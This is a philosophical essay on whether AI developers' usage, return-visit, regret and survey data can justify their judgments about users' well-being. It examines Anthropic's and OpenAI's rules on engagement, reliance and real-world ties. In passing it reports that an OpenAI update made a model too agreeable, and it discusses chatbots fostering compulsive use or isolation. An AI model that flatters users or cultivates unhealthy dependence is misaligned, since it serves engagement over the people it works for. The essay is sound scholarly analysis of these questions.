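# Usage, regret and well-being data as evidence for AI developers' judgments of the good

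## Neutrality, judgments of the good and what developers' rules assume

Companies that build AI chatbots write rules for how their models should behave. Many of the rules protect other people, such as those against helping anyone build a bomb or plan a fraud. Some concern the user's own life. The model should not flatter users or encourage a lonely person to give up on friends, and it should suggest a break when a session runs long. A rule like that makes sense only if its author holds a judgment of the good, meaning a claim that some activity, relationship or trait makes a person's life better or worse.

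OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, can count how often people come back, see which answers got a thumbs-up, search conversations for signs of distress or attachment, and run surveys and experiments. Whether this evidence amounts to knowledge of what is good for people is partly an empirical question and partly a philosophical one. The question matters because of an old argument that the powerful should not act on their views about how others should live, since they do not know enough to do it well.

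### Three views about steering people

Political philosophers developed the relevant positions with governments in mind. Neutrality is the view that nobody should justify a policy by claiming that one conception of the good life is better than others. A neutral government can ban assault, because people with almost any aims have reason to want the ban, but it cannot subsidise opera on the ground that opera lovers live better than football fans. If an adult asks a chatbot for a companion persona to talk to every evening, a neutral developer provides one, is honest about what it is, and takes no position on whether the conversations are good for them.

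Perfectionism is the view that policy may rest on judgments about which ways of living are worthwhile, whether or not the people affected want or enjoy them. A perfectionist developer might train the same chatbot to keep nudging the man toward human company, even if he were perfectly content, because it judges friendship with people to be a better part of a life than attachment to software.

Means paternalism steers people toward aims they already hold, without judging the aims. For example, if a student has told a chatbot that she wants to finish her thesis by June, the chatbot might bring up the thesis two hours into a conversation about a television series.

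A perfectionist nudge and a means-paternalist reminder can look identical until the user's aims change. If the student drops the thesis, a means paternalist has no further reason to remind her of it, but a perfectionist about friendship keeps nudging the man even after he has thought it over and still prefers the chatbot.

TechRadar's *Sam Altman is ‘uneasy’ about the way people use ChatGPT* (2025) gives a figure from Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, of over 700 million ChatGPT users a week in August 2025. At that size, a change in one model's manner is a little like a change in public policy, so the old arguments about governments apply to some extent. The comparison is limited because a company is not a state, and a user who dislikes a chatbot's manner can cancel.

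### What makes a life go well

Well-being is how well a life goes for the person living it, and philosophers disagree about what it consists in. Suppose the man with the companion chatbot has also let his friendships lapse.

Hedonists hold that well-being is pleasure and the absence of suffering, so he is doing well if his life feels good overall. Desire-satisfaction theorists hold that well-being is getting what one wants. Many of them count only the desires a person would have if well informed and thinking clearly, so it matters whether he would still want these evenings if he understood their effect on him. Objective list theorists think that certain things, usually including friendship, knowledge and achievement, are good for a person whether or not he wants or enjoys them, and he is now short of friendship. Perfectionist theories of well-being tie a good life to developing and exercising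 human capacities such as reason and sociability, so it matters whether his are growing or declining.

Two different views are called perfectionism and are easily confused. A perfectionist theory of well-being concerns what is good for someone, while political perfectionism concerns what policy may be based on. Someone can believe that a good life consists in developing human capacities and also believe that no company should promote that kind of life.

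### Anthropic's rules on engagement and reliance

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the character and values that Anthropic wants its model to have. Anthropic uses the text at several stages of training. Claude also draws on it to write practice conversations and rank possible answers, which Anthropic then uses to train later models.

Askell and colleagues say that in any request, Claude should attend to what the user wants now, the deeper aim behind it, and the unstated standards an answer should meet. Claude should also respect the user's autonomy and care about their well-being, giving weight to "the long-term flourishing of the user and not just their immediate interests". They give a modest example in which a user mentions that their boss will fire them unless the code gets fixed, and Claude notices the stress and considers whether to address it.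 They offer no evidence about what flourishing is or which users lack it. They justify this attention to flourishing as care for the person, and they warn against paternalism.

They are more definite about engagement. Claude should not be sycophantic, and it should not foster "excessive engagement or reliance on itself" where this is against the person's genuine interest. They support this by noting that media built to capture attention can fail to serve its audience's long-term interests. They cite no study for this, though few readers would need one. The ideal is a trusted friend, whom we go back to because the friend adds something to our lives and not because we feel a compulsion. People return for both reasons, so counting return visits doesn't show which one is at work.

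They accept reliance on Claude if the user would still approve of it on reflection. For example, a user who needs a working script may have no wish to learn programming, and can simply let Claude write it. That changes if the person has said they want to improve their skills, or if Claude can reasonably infer that the dependence is bad for them. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while showing that it cares about the person "having other beneficial sources of support".

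Askell and colleagues give no separate ground for choosing this test. It reads like means paternalism, because the person's own considered view sets the standard. But Claude never observes that reflection. It has to guess what the user would endorse after informed and unhurried thought, and such guesses tend to absorb the guesser's own idea of a sensible life. The emotional-support case shows how easily this happens, since the guidance treats other sources of support as worth having even if the user has expressed no wish for more company. Data might help here, because a developer that asked users months later which kinds of reliance they were glad of would have something better than a guess.

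The hardest part is serving people's long-term good without imposing a private notion of it. For this, Askell and colleagues point Claude to "humanity's accumulated wisdom" about being a good presence in someone's life. They say this wisdom includes the views that flattery, manipulation, fostering isolation and enabling unhealthy patterns are corrosive; that paternalism and moralising are disrespectful; and that honesty, encouraging genuine connection and supporting a person's growth show real care.

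The judgment here rests openly on common moral knowledge. That is a respectable basis, and a developer that relied on it alone would need no user data. But a judgment that nearly everyone shares is still a judgment of the good, and some people sincerely reject parts of this one. A hermit, for example, has thought about isolation and chosen it. People also agree less than they appear to. Everyone opposes unhealthy patterns, but people disagree about whether two hours a night with a chatbot is one, and chatbots are too new for proverbial wisdom to cover the question.

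Anthropic wants Claude to treat users as intelligent adults who can determine what is good for them, but admits that the question of how much latitude to give users is "frankly, a difficult one". Trusting users' judgment conflicts with limiting their latitude whenever a user decides that using the chatbot more is good for him.

### OpenAI's rules on time, breaks and other people

OpenAI comes closer to grounding a judgment in data. In *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for*, a post of 4 August 2025, the company wrote that it does not measure success by time spent or clicks. It cares more about whether people leave having done what they came for, and it added that less time in the product is often a sign that the product worked. It does track whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, and it treats a return visit as a sign that they found the product useful. The post asserts this link between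 returning and usefulness without a study to support it.

OpenAI announced break reminders in the same post. During a long session, it asks users in a pop-up box whether this is a good time for a break. The box has two buttons, one to keep chatting and one marked "This was helpful". OpenAI says the reminders are meant to keep users in control of their time. It did not say how long is too long or give evidence that people who stop at that point are better off. The reminder is easy to defend as means paternalism, provided that a good share of users already want to spend less time chatting, and the others can continue with one click.

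Under OpenAI's rule, when a user asks "Should I break up with my boyfriend?", ChatGPT should not answer but should ask questions, weigh pros and cons, and help the user think. The only reason OpenAI gives is a maxim about "guiding—not deciding" when people face personal challenges. It could have given a good epistemic reason, which is that a chatbot has heard only one side of the story. Without that reason, the rule depends on the belief that working out such a decision is better for a person than being told the answer, even if they have asked to be told. Many people believe this, but it is a judgment about the worth of running one's own life, and data on how often users return to ChatGPT are not evidence for or against it.

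According to the post, more than 90 physicians in over 30 countries helped write scoring guides for complex conversations, and OpenAI was setting up an advisory group of experts on mental health, youth development and human-computer interaction. But the company described the experts' work mainly in connection with critical moments, such as signs of mental or emotional distress, and did not credit them with the break reminder or the rule about boyfriends. It also admitted that an update earlier that year had made the model too agreeable, and promised better measures of long-term usefulness. The post ends with a test that involves no measurement: if someone we love turned to ChatGPT for support, would we feel reassured?

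On 27 October 2025, OpenAI added its firmest rule on reliance to the Model Spec, its public rulebook for model behaviour. The new section, "Respect real-world ties", forbids the assistant from engaging the user in any relationship that undermines the user's "capacity or desire for meaningful human interactions and interpersonal relationships" (OpenAI, 2025). According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company updated the Spec again in December 2025 and August 2026, each time adding guidance on teenagers and announcing no change to this rule for adults.

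The rule is a strong judgment of the good because of its rank and its use of the word "desire". OpenAI sorts its instructions by authority and prefers to put them at the lowest level, where context alone can override them, partly to avoid being paternalistic. The rule on ties is at the top level, called "root", so neither users nor businesses building on the model can switch it off. Most other root-level rules concern catastrophic risk, physical harm and breaking the law. The word "desire" matters because a rule that protected only the capacity for friendship would leave people free not to use it. This one treats a loss of interest in other people as a harm in itself, at least when the chatbot causes it. That is compatible with neutrality if the chatbot manipulated the user, but much harder to reconcile with it if the user simply came to prefer the chatbot.

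The worked examples contain further judgments. In one, a user reports romantic feelings for the assistant, which replies that the feelings are fine if they do not harm real relationships or cause withdrawal "from what really matters in life". In another, a user is about to stop talking to all their friends, and the assistant suggests that this might leave them more alone in the long run. Someone could check that prediction, but could not check in the same way a judgment about what really matters in life.

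The section includes no reason for the rule. OpenAI gave one the same day in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), where it described work with more than 170 clinicians and reported figures from its own traffic. It had written a guide that separates healthy engagement from concerning patterns, such as exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations. It estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment, or about a million people based on the August user figure.

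OpenAI used both expert advice and data here. It first defined the types of harm, then began to measure them using test conversations, real conversations and user research, and had outside experts review the definitions. Because the definitions came first, the resulting percentage measures how many users fit a description that people had already judged worrying, not whether those users fared worse than others. The experts also disagreed with each other at times. Clinicians rating whether a model's answer was desirable agreed 71 to 77% of the time across mental health, suicide and emotional reliance combined, compared with the 50% expected from two people flipping coins.

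Elsewhere OpenAI sounds like a neutralist. In a post on teenagers' safety, it gave its internal maxim as "Treat our adult users like adults", and explained this as extending freedom as far as possible without causing harm or undermining anyone else's freedom. For example, ChatGPT will not flirt much by default, but an adult who asks for flirtation should get it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the company's models do not choose which instructions to obey according to OpenAI's own view of what is good for society, because that would leave it "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". Yet the same article restates a commitment to optimise for user benefit and against "non-beneficial time-on-site", which requires somebody to decide which time is non-beneficial.

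Altman has made such decisions in public. In August 2025, he said he was proud that OpenAI had resisted temptations such as a "sex bot avatar", which might have increased short-term growth or revenue but did not fit the company's long-term goal (Fortune, 2025). By October, Fortune reported, the company had changed its position on erotic material.

The Model Spec shows how a developer can present its own view of the good life as deference to users. When instructions are ambiguous, the assistant should assume that users have a weak preference for "self-actualization, kindness, the pursuit of truth, and the general flourishing of humanity". A perfectionist philosopher could have written the same list of worthwhile things, but OpenAI presents them as things users already want, which makes the rule a form of means paternalism. That users do want them is an empirical claim, which OpenAI does not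 document there.

### The argument from data

In most of these rules, the judgment comes from common moral knowledge or clinicians, or has no stated source. Developers use data mainly to count cases of something they have already classed as good or bad. Return visits are the one clear exception. A developer could try to do better, and the argument that it might succeed follows.

1. A standard objection to perfectionism is that those in power do not know what is good for other people.
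2. Developers hold extensive data on how their product affects people.
3. Those data show what benefits users.
4. So the objection is weaker against developers.

John Stuart Mill raised the objection from ignorance in *On Liberty* (1859). He argued that ordinary people know their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can, and that when the public interferes with purely personal conduct, it will probably do so wrongly. Many opponents of perfectionism also object that even a ruler who knew exactly what was good for people would wrong them by running their lives on that basis. The argument does not answer this second objection. At most, it weakens the objection from ignorance. A developer that accepted every step would still need to show that it has the right to act on what it knows.

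Developers' own statements support the claim about data. On 11 August 2025, after many users had protested at the loss of GPT-4o, an older model to which some had become attached, Altman published a post on X (reproduced in Kellogg, 2025, *Bluesky Thread*). He gave several reasons for thinking that OpenAI could make heavy reliance on ChatGPT turn out well. One was that OpenAI has "much better tech to help us measure how we are doing" than earlier generations of technology had. For example, he wrote, the product can talk to users to find out how they are getting on with their short- and long-term goals. He described the post as his current thinking, not yet an official OpenAI position.

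A television network could learn how many people watched a programme, but very little about whether they were glad they had. A chatbot can ask users whether they are glad they used it, and users often tell it about their jobs, marriages and insomnia without being asked.

Altman also said he would count it as success if people get good advice, make progress toward their own goals, and grow more satisfied with their lives over years, even if they rely on ChatGPT a lot. He would count it as failure if a user felt better after each conversation but drifted away from longer-term well-being, "however they define it", or wanted to use ChatGPT less and felt unable to. Nearly all of this is means paternalism, since the user sets the goals and defines well-being, and the company measures progress. Developers who went no further would have little need to answer the objection from ignorance about ends,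 because they would make no claims about ends, but the rule on real-world ties does make such a claim.

The argument depends mainly on the claim that the data show what benefits users, and how plausible that claim is depends on what counts as a benefit. If hedonists are right, repeated mood surveys come fairly close to measuring benefit directly. On a desire theory, the relevant data are users' progress toward their goals and their later approval, corrected for desires that rest on ignorance. An objective list theorist can use data to find out whether users have friends or are learning anything, but must first decide that friends and learning belong on the list. A perfectionist must likewise first decide which capacities matter.

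Suppose a trial found that heavy use of a chatbot leads people to see their friends less. The developer would know this consequence more reliably than the interfering public Mill described could have. To call it a loss, the developer would also have to judge that time with friends was worth more than whatever replaced it. It might base that judgment on what the users themselves later say, if what people say about their lives is good evidence of how their lives are going.

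## When data about a person are evidence of that person's good

Economists faced a version of this problem long before chatbots existed. To judge whether a bridge would make people better off, a government's economists may do a cost-benefit analysis. They estimate what people would pay for the bridge, take the sum as a sign of how much people want it, and count satisfying that preference as a gain in welfare, or well-being. The last step seems to equate being better off with getting what one prefers, which can't be right as it stands, because people give money to strangers at a cost to themselves and pay for medicines that do nothing.

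In *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012), the philosopher Daniel Hausman rejects attempts to define welfare by preferences but treats preferences as evidence of it. Hausman and McPherson (2009) had already argued in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics* that people's preferences are a reliable sign of what is good for them when they are pursuing their own interests and judge those interests reasonably well. Similarly, OpenAI could treat a return visit as a sign of benefit without believing that returning is itself a benefit.

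### Hausman's conditions

On the evidential view, as Hersch describes it in *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?*, a person's choice is evidence of what is good for them only if they have true beliefs about the available options, are a competent judge of what is good for them, and are choosing for their own benefit. Someone who drinks from a glass without knowing that it contains arsenic has not shown that arsenic is good for her. A hungry person who gives his sandwich to a famished stranger knows what he is doing, but his choice is not about his own welfare.

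Chatbot users could fail in the same ways. A woman who thinks she is typing to a licensed therapist is wrong about her options. A man in the first weeks of grief may be a poor judge of whether talking to a chatbot that imitates his late wife helps him. A father who opens the app every evening to help his daughter with fractions is choosing for her sake, so his repeated use is little evidence of how his own life is going.

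Hersch's most useful example here is a smoker who knows that she could quit and correctly judges that smoking is bad for her, but lights another cigarette out of weakness of will. Hersch treats her choice, like that of the man with the sandwich, as one that does not aim at the chooser's own well-being. A shop's sales records would not distinguish her from someone who smokes with a clear mind and thinks it worth the risk.

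In *Why Satisfy Preferences?*, Hausman (2012) concludes that there is little reason to satisfy a preference when the conditions are not met. That seems too hasty if he means every kind of reason. Hersch notes that following people's preferences may show more respect for their autonomy, and a developer might serve an adult's foolish request for that reason alone. But the developer should then say so, and should not present the request as evidence that the service benefits the user.

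Without some idea of what a person's good is, an observer can't say that she judges it competently, and so can't tell whether the conditions hold. Hausman accepts this but thinks platitudes are enough, meaning things that nearly everyone agrees on without a theory, such as that enjoyment makes a life better and illness makes it worse. If people facing a certain kind of choice mostly pick what is better according to these platitudes, economists can trust their judgment in choices of that kind.

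If platitudes show what is good for people, there seems to be no need to study their choices. Hersch answers on Hausman's behalf that the platitudes cover only the easy cases. Policy-makers can use the easy cases to learn when people choose well, and then trust people's choices in similar situations where no platitude applies. His examples of unclear cases include compulsory health insurance and the choice between cotton and polyester school uniforms.

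A developer could reason this way too. It might confirm that people who return to a chatbot for help with tax forms get their forms right, and infer that return visits are a good sign in other practical tasks. The inference gets weaker as the cases get less alike. Talking to a companion persona for two hours every night is very different from getting help with tax forms, so the inference is weak in the case for which a developer most wants evidence.

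Sarch (2015), in *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, objects that the evidential strategy is unfinished because its defenders still have to show that self-interested preferences are reliable enough to serve as evidence. The objection seems right, and reliability probably depends on what people are judging. They may be good judges of which explanation of long division they understood but bad judges of how they will feel after another hour online.

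A developer might hope to correct unreliable preferences by working out what users would want if they made no mistakes. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* criticises this method, which many behavioural economists favour and which Hausman endorsed in his 2012 book. The paper objects that the method assumes each person has an inner rational agent whose consistent preferences are distorted by psychological error, when there may be no such agent. How long a lonely man "really" wants to talk may depend on how tired he is and how the question is worded, with no further fact about what he wants. Anthropic's test of what a person would endorse on reflection faces the same difficulty.

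### When the measures disagree

Hersch's main complaint is that Hausman's argument works equally well for measures other than choice. For example, a survey that asks people how satisfied they are with their life as a whole is good evidence if they can judge how their lives are going. According to common platitudes, they often can. But in experiments from the 1980s that Hersch cites, people reported much greater happiness with their whole lives after finding a dime on a copying machine or getting a chocolate bar. A dime doesn't plausibly improve a life that much, so people sometimes misjudge how their lives are going. Surveys, like choices, are therefore trustworthy only in some conditions.

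If choices and surveys both qualify as evidence but conflict, Hausman's account gives no way to decide between them. Hersch answers the reply that such conflicts are rare or trivial with cases, including a study of colonoscopy patients by Donald Redelmeier and Daniel Kahneman (1996). The patients' later verdicts on the procedure barely correlated with its length (0.03) but correlated well (0.67) with the average of the worst pain and the pain in the last three minutes. People who judge this way will prefer a longer procedure with more total pain if it ends gently. An observer who adds up the pain moment by moment would choose the shorter one for them.

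Hersch sees three options, none of them attractive: adopt a theory of well-being, choose a measure for practical reasons such as convenience, or stop trying to promote well-being. Developers will be tempted by convenience because return visits are very easy to count, but that doesn't make return visits better evidence of anyone's good.

The impasse is a little less general than Hersch suggests. Some conflicts can be resolved by learning more about the person. If the smoker says she wishes she could stop, we have good reason to discount her purchases and believe her words, and we don't need a theory of well-being to see this. The companion user from the last section is a harder case. Even if he is cheerful, well informed and sure that he likes his evenings, his lapsed friendships suggest that he is doing badly, while his mood suggests that he is doing well. Learning more about how well he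 chooses would not settle which of them matters, so the choice of data depends on the theory of well-being.

| Theory of well-being | Data that bear on it most directly | What those data leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | Mood reports, repeated over days or weeks | Whether people report their feelings accurately |
| Desire satisfaction | Choices, stated aims and progress towards them | Whether the person would keep the desire if better informed |
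| Objective list | Records of friendship, skill or knowledge | What belongs on the list, and how much each item counts |
| Perfectionist | Repeated tests of abilities such as reasoning | Which abilities are worth developing |

The rows overlap in practice. A hedonist can care about records of friendship, because friends usually make people happier, but won't need them once good data on mood are available. An objective list theorist will still care about them.

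These are all indirect measures of well-being. Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, a study mostly by researchers at Google, that developers have to rely on proxies, which are measurable things they expect to vary with well-being. A proxy has high construct validity if it closely tracks what it stands for, and the proxies that are easiest to measure often have lower validity. Even a plausible proxy can be weak. One study found that current illness, which researchers had expected to be a strong proxy for well-being near the end of life, accounted for only 20% of the variation in how well older people said they were doing.

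### Preferences that adapt

Sometimes the thing a person is judging has already changed the standards they judge it by. The discussion so far assumes that those standards stay fixed while an observer tries to infer them.

In *Sour grapes* (2016, first published in 1983), Elster uses the fable of the fox who cannot reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. If welfare is getting what one wants, keeping the grapes from the fox does not reduce his welfare, since he no longer wants them. But he thinks they are sour only because he cannot have them, so his opinion is a bad reason for keeping them from him. Elster calls a preference formed this way adaptive.

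Ingrid Robeyns's LibreTexts chapter *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* traces how others widened the idea. The economist Amartya Sen was thinking of people in severe poverty, who may be hungry, ill and without shelter but still score high on happiness after learning to "take pleasure in small mercies". He concluded that mental states are the wrong measure of how well off people are. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum calls preferences adaptive when people do not want certain basic opportunities because injustice, ignorance or unreflective habit has deformed their wants. The philosopher Serene Khader calls a preference adaptive only if it conflicts with the person's basic flourishing, formed in conditions bad for flourishing, and would probably not have formed in better conditions.

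Elster's definition describes only a process, so in principle a researcher could identify a case by tracking what someone wanted before and after an option disappeared. To apply Khader's definition, the researcher must first know what basic flourishing is. A developer that calls a user's contentment adaptive in her sense has therefore already made a judgment of the good, and can't use the finding as independent support for that judgment.

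Both kinds of story could fit the companion user. Perhaps his friends moved away and he now says he never much liked going out, like the fox who decided the grapes were sour. Or perhaps his friends are still nearby, but after a year with a conversation partner who is always free and never bored, he finds them slow and self-absorbed. This second case differs from sour grapes because he could still see his friends, but his approval has a similar defect as evidence, since the product helped set the standard by which he now judges it.

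Gabriel and colleagues warn that in long relationships between users and assistants, it may become hard to tell whether an assistant has improved someone's well-being or the person has adapted to the assistant, in which case the measure of well-being may no longer be useful. They mention a study in which researchers deliberately made some versions of a search engine worse. People using the worse versions succeeded at their searches just as often because they had changed how they searched, so the success rate alone did not show that those versions were worse.

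Adapted preferences can still be evidence of a person's good. *In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009) argues that many of them are fully rational, and that the person's own appraisal of the preference separates the good ones from the bad. A runner who takes up chess after a knee injury may be very glad to have become someone who loves chess. The appraisal may have adapted too, but so may anyone's standards, including those of the people who write rules for chatbots, so this isn't a reason to ignore users in particular.

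It is unclear how common adaptation is. Robeyns cites Tania Burchardt's analysis of a group of people born in Britain in 1970, which found that past deprivation strongly influenced whether sixteen-year-olds who could have stayed in full-time education chose to do so. But David Clark, writing about poor countries, found only limited support for the adaptation argument. Robeyns also reports Khader's warning that observers can see adaptation where there is none, because they mistake a lack of options for a state of mind, miss sensible trade-offs, or fail to recognise a good life unlike their own. A night nurse with ordinary views about friendship may talk to a chatbot at four in the morning because nobody they could call is awake.

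### Mill's competent judges

If a product can change its users' standards, it makes sense to ask people who know life with it and without it. John Stuart Mill proposed a test of this kind in the second chapter of *Utilitarianism* (1863). Mill was a hedonist, but he thought some pleasures were better in kind, not just greater in amount, and he needed a way to tell which. He proposed that one pleasure is better than another if "all or almost all who have experience of both" decidedly prefer it, leaving aside any feeling that they ought to. If they would keep it even though it brought more discontent, and would not trade it for any quantity of the other, it is superior in quality. Where they disagree, the majority decides. Mill saw no other way to settle the matter, since even which of two pains is sharper has to be judged by people who have felt both.

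A large developer can count people's preferences on a scale that Mill could not have imagined, because hundreds of millions of people have tried its product for homework, gossip, grief and code. But this test requires judges who know both sides, and the company's records cover mainly one. They show the evening a user spent with the chatbot, but not the evening he would otherwise have spent with his brother, unless he happens to mention it. People who tried the product and left drop out of the records, though they may be the best judges, and some young users will never have known adult life without it.

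The test works better for comparing two versions of the same product. The people who protested the loss of GPT-4o could compare it with its replacement. But the protesters were self-selected, so their protest doesn't show what all or almost all users preferred.

Mill also had to explain why some people who have known the higher pleasures give them up. He said that some choose the nearer good out of weakness, knowing it to be worse, and that others have lost the capacity for the better one, which he called "a very tender plant" that dies from lack of use. He doubted that anyone still equally open to both kinds of pleasure had ever calmly preferred the lower. Both explanations are plausible for some people, and the second is close to OpenAI's worry about users who lose the desire for human company.

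They could also shield Mill's view from contrary evidence, because he could dismiss every judge who disagrees as weak or damaged. A developer could likewise dismiss its contented heavy users or its unhappy former users, depending on which answer it wanted. It could guard against this by deciding beforehand what would show a lost capacity. For example, if the companion user still enjoys dinner with friends when he goes but usually prefers to stay in, he has kept the capacity and his preference deserves to count.

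### Whether anyone can know the good

Hausman's platitudes and Mill's judges both depend on people knowing something about what makes a life go well. A sceptic goes further than the objection from ignorance and defends neutrality by arguing that nobody, powerful or not, can know which lives are better.

In *Beyond Neutrality* (1997), Sher defends the view that governments may promote the good and challenges this argument among others. Sher begins the chapter *Knowing about the good* by observing that most neutralists do not depend on the argument. Many of them say or imply that people can sometimes know what is good. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin even thought that scepticism undermines the case for letting people choose their own ideals, because that freedom matters so much only if some choices really are better than others.

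Sher thinks the most effective answer to those who do rest their case on scepticism is to produce the kind of argument they say nobody can give. He therefore spends the second half of the book defending an account of the good. On his account, some things have value that does not come from anyone's wanting or enjoying them, and part of that value lies in realising broad capacities that humans share.

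As a reply to a blanket denial, this is fair. The sceptic says that no rational defence of such a view is possible, and one successful defence would refute that. But the reply depends entirely on whether the defence succeeds. It also gives a developer no special standing, because a bus driver can use an argument about human capacities just as well as a company with a billion conversations on file. The company might know better which capacities people use and enjoy using, but the claim that developing them is good comes from the philosophical argument.

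Data matter more to a point that Sher concedes to the other side. Like Mill in *On Liberty*, he presumes that people know their own desires best and care most about their own satisfaction. For anyone who thinks that all value depends on what people want or enjoy, these are special reasons to doubt that governments can promote the good effectively. A developer's records sometimes weaken the presumption about knowledge. For example, a user may sincerely believe that he is usually asleep by midnight when server records show otherwise. But such records don't weaken the presumption that he cares more about his own life than the company does.

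### How far one piece of data should move an estimate

Suppose a developer has settled on what it means by benefit and wants to know whether a particular user is benefiting. An observation supports one hypothesis over another only if it is more likely under the first than under the second. The ratio of these two probabilities, called the likelihood ratio, determines how much the observation should change an estimate. People often notice that users who benefit come back, see a user come back, and conclude that he is benefiting, without asking how likely he would be to come back if he were not.

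Suppose a developer thinks that any given user either benefits from the product, with probability 0.7, or uses it compulsively, with probability 0.3. (Real people can do both at once, but this invented example leaves that out.) Suppose also that both kinds of user have a 0.8 chance of returning this week. Among 1,000 such users, 560 of the 700 who benefit would return, and so would 240 of the 300 compulsive ones. If a user returns, the probability that they benefit is therefore 560 out of 800, which is still 0.7, so the developer has learned nothing from the visit about which kind of user this is.

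If each return visit is equally likely under both hypotheses, even a hundred visits leave the estimate at 0.7, so a company can have an enormous amount of this kind of data without it changing the estimate. If compulsion made a return visit more likely than benefit did, say 0.95 against 0.8, a visit would lower the estimate slightly, to 0.66.

Now suppose that the developer asks users whether they regret the time they spent. Let 5% of benefiting users report regret, and 30% of compulsive ones. If the user reports regret, the estimate becomes:

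P(benefit | regret) = (0.7 × 0.05) / (0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.30) = 0.035 / 0.125 = 0.28

A single answer has taken the user from probably benefiting to probably not, because regret is six times as likely under compulsion. If he reports no regret, the estimate rises only a little:

P(benefit | no regret) = (0.7 × 0.95) / (0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.70) = 0.665 / 0.875 = 0.76

If a user reports no regret, that is weak evidence that the product is good for them, because most compulsive users in the example report no regret either. Of the 1,000 users, 875 report no regret, and 210 of those use the product compulsively. A developer could truthfully say that 87.5% of its users report no regret, but that figure would be a poor guide to how many people it was helping.

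Adaptation can make reports of regret weaker evidence. If heavy use gradually persuades people that their evenings were well spent, so that only 10% of compulsive users report regret, a report lowers the estimate to 0.54 instead of 0.28, and the absence of one raises it only to 0.71. If the figure fell to 5%, the same as for users who benefit, answers about regret would, like return visits, be no evidence of whether a user benefits.

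The arithmetic is easy given the probabilities, but it is hard to see where a developer would get them. To learn that 5% of benefiting users report regret, it would need a group of users it already knew were benefiting, identified by something other than their regrets. It could follow people for a year, interview them at length, or, as Hausman suggests, start from cases so clear that nobody disputes them. Each method relies on some prior view of what a benefit looks like.

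## Usage and return visits as signs of benefit

Adults choose whether to use a chatbot and could spend the time on something else, so when someone returns the next day, the natural explanation is that the first visit went well enough. Economists call this reasoning revealed preference, meaning that what people choose, given what they give up for it, shows what they prefer. OpenAI uses the same reasoning when it claims that return visits show ChatGPT is useful. Unlike survey answers, choices require people to give up time or money, and people tend to drop things that don't help them. Many people, for example, have deleted a language app within a month of downloading it.

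People who use chatbots more often also tend to say they value them more. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked about 1,900 American users in March 2026 whether they would give up all AI chatbots for a month in exchange for one of seven randomly assigned sums between $1 and $500. The researchers used the share who accepted each sum to estimate that the average user would want $124.50 and the median user about $11. Frequency of use predicted people's valuations better than anything else in the survey, and the median was about $37 higher for regular users than for infrequent ones.

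People who use chatbots a lot mostly say they would miss them more. This is better evidence of wanting than of benefit, since a heavy smoker would also ask a high price for a month without cigarettes. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate leaves out harms such as "digital addiction", and that people may answer differently when no money will change hands. The average also describes few users, since half would give up chatbots for about the price of a lunch and 12% refused even $500.

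### A user in two minds

A party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps might conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill it, when the guest may be hoping that someone will take the bowl away. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models this mistake mathematically. It assumes that a company wants only to make its users happy, so any failure comes from misreading the data, not from greed.

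In the model, a user goes through a stream of items, such as posts or videos. An impulsive part of the user reacts only to the item in front of it. A reflective part looks ahead, and the model treats its preferences as the user's real ones. Three quantities describe the content:

- Value (v) is what an average item is worth to the reflective part while it is still interested.
- Span (q) is the probability, after each item, that the reflective part still wants more.
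- Moreishness (p) is the probability that an item hooks the impulsive part, which then goes straight on to the next one.

The user could also be doing something else, worth W per item. During the first phase of a session, the reflective part is getting something out of it. This phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, with a net gain of v − W on each. Then the reflective part has had enough, but the impulsive part may carry on for a while, gaining nothing and losing W each time. Adding the phases gives:

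Expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Expected net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Span and moreishness both make sessions longer, but as long as v is greater than W, more span makes the user better off and more moreishness makes the user worse off. Here are some invented cases with v = 3 and W = 1.

| Span (q) | Moreishness (p) | Expected items | Expected net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
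| 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 0 |

The two designs with five-item sessions look the same to a company that tracks average session length, though one gives users ten times the benefit of the other. In the last row, the user gains nothing on balance. The reflective part decides whether to visit, so if p rose any further, the user would stay away. If a company kept making its content more moreish, usage would therefore rise steadily to a peak where users gained nothing, and then they would abruptly quit.

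Kleinberg and colleagues' main theorem is that if a company picks the content that maximises engagement when other content would have been better for users, the engaging content must be either more moreish than the best content, or longer in span and lower in value. The second case can occur without compulsion. Their example is a long series of instructional videos when a short one would have done. A chatbot that takes twelve messages to fix a spreadsheet formula would have the same fault.

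They also prove that maximising engagement comes close to maximising benefit if none of the available content is very moreish and all of it is worth about the same. So usage data can be a good guide, but the company has to know what kind of content it has, which it can't learn from session lengths alone.

Return visits are a better sign of benefit than session length in this model, because the reflective part of the user decides whether to return. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore suggest that companies track how many people visit and how often, as well as how long they stay. This gives some support to OpenAI's preference for return visits over time spent. But a return visit shows only that the user expects a net benefit, and someone who expects a benefit of 1 comes back just as someone who expects 10 does.

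It also matters that users in the model can predict how a session will go. If they can't, a design that leaves them worse off can get more usage, as a simplified example (not from the paper) shows. Let q now be the chance that a user continues after each item for any reason, impulsive or reflective, so that the expected session is 1/(1 − q) items. Design A has q = 0.5 and a net value of +1 per item, so on average the user sees 2 items and gains 2. Design B has q = 0.95 and a net value of −0.2 per item, so on average the user sees 20 items, ten times as many, and loses 4.

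In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, nobody would open design B, because they would foresee the loss. But real people might open it every night if they believed each time that they would stop after two items.

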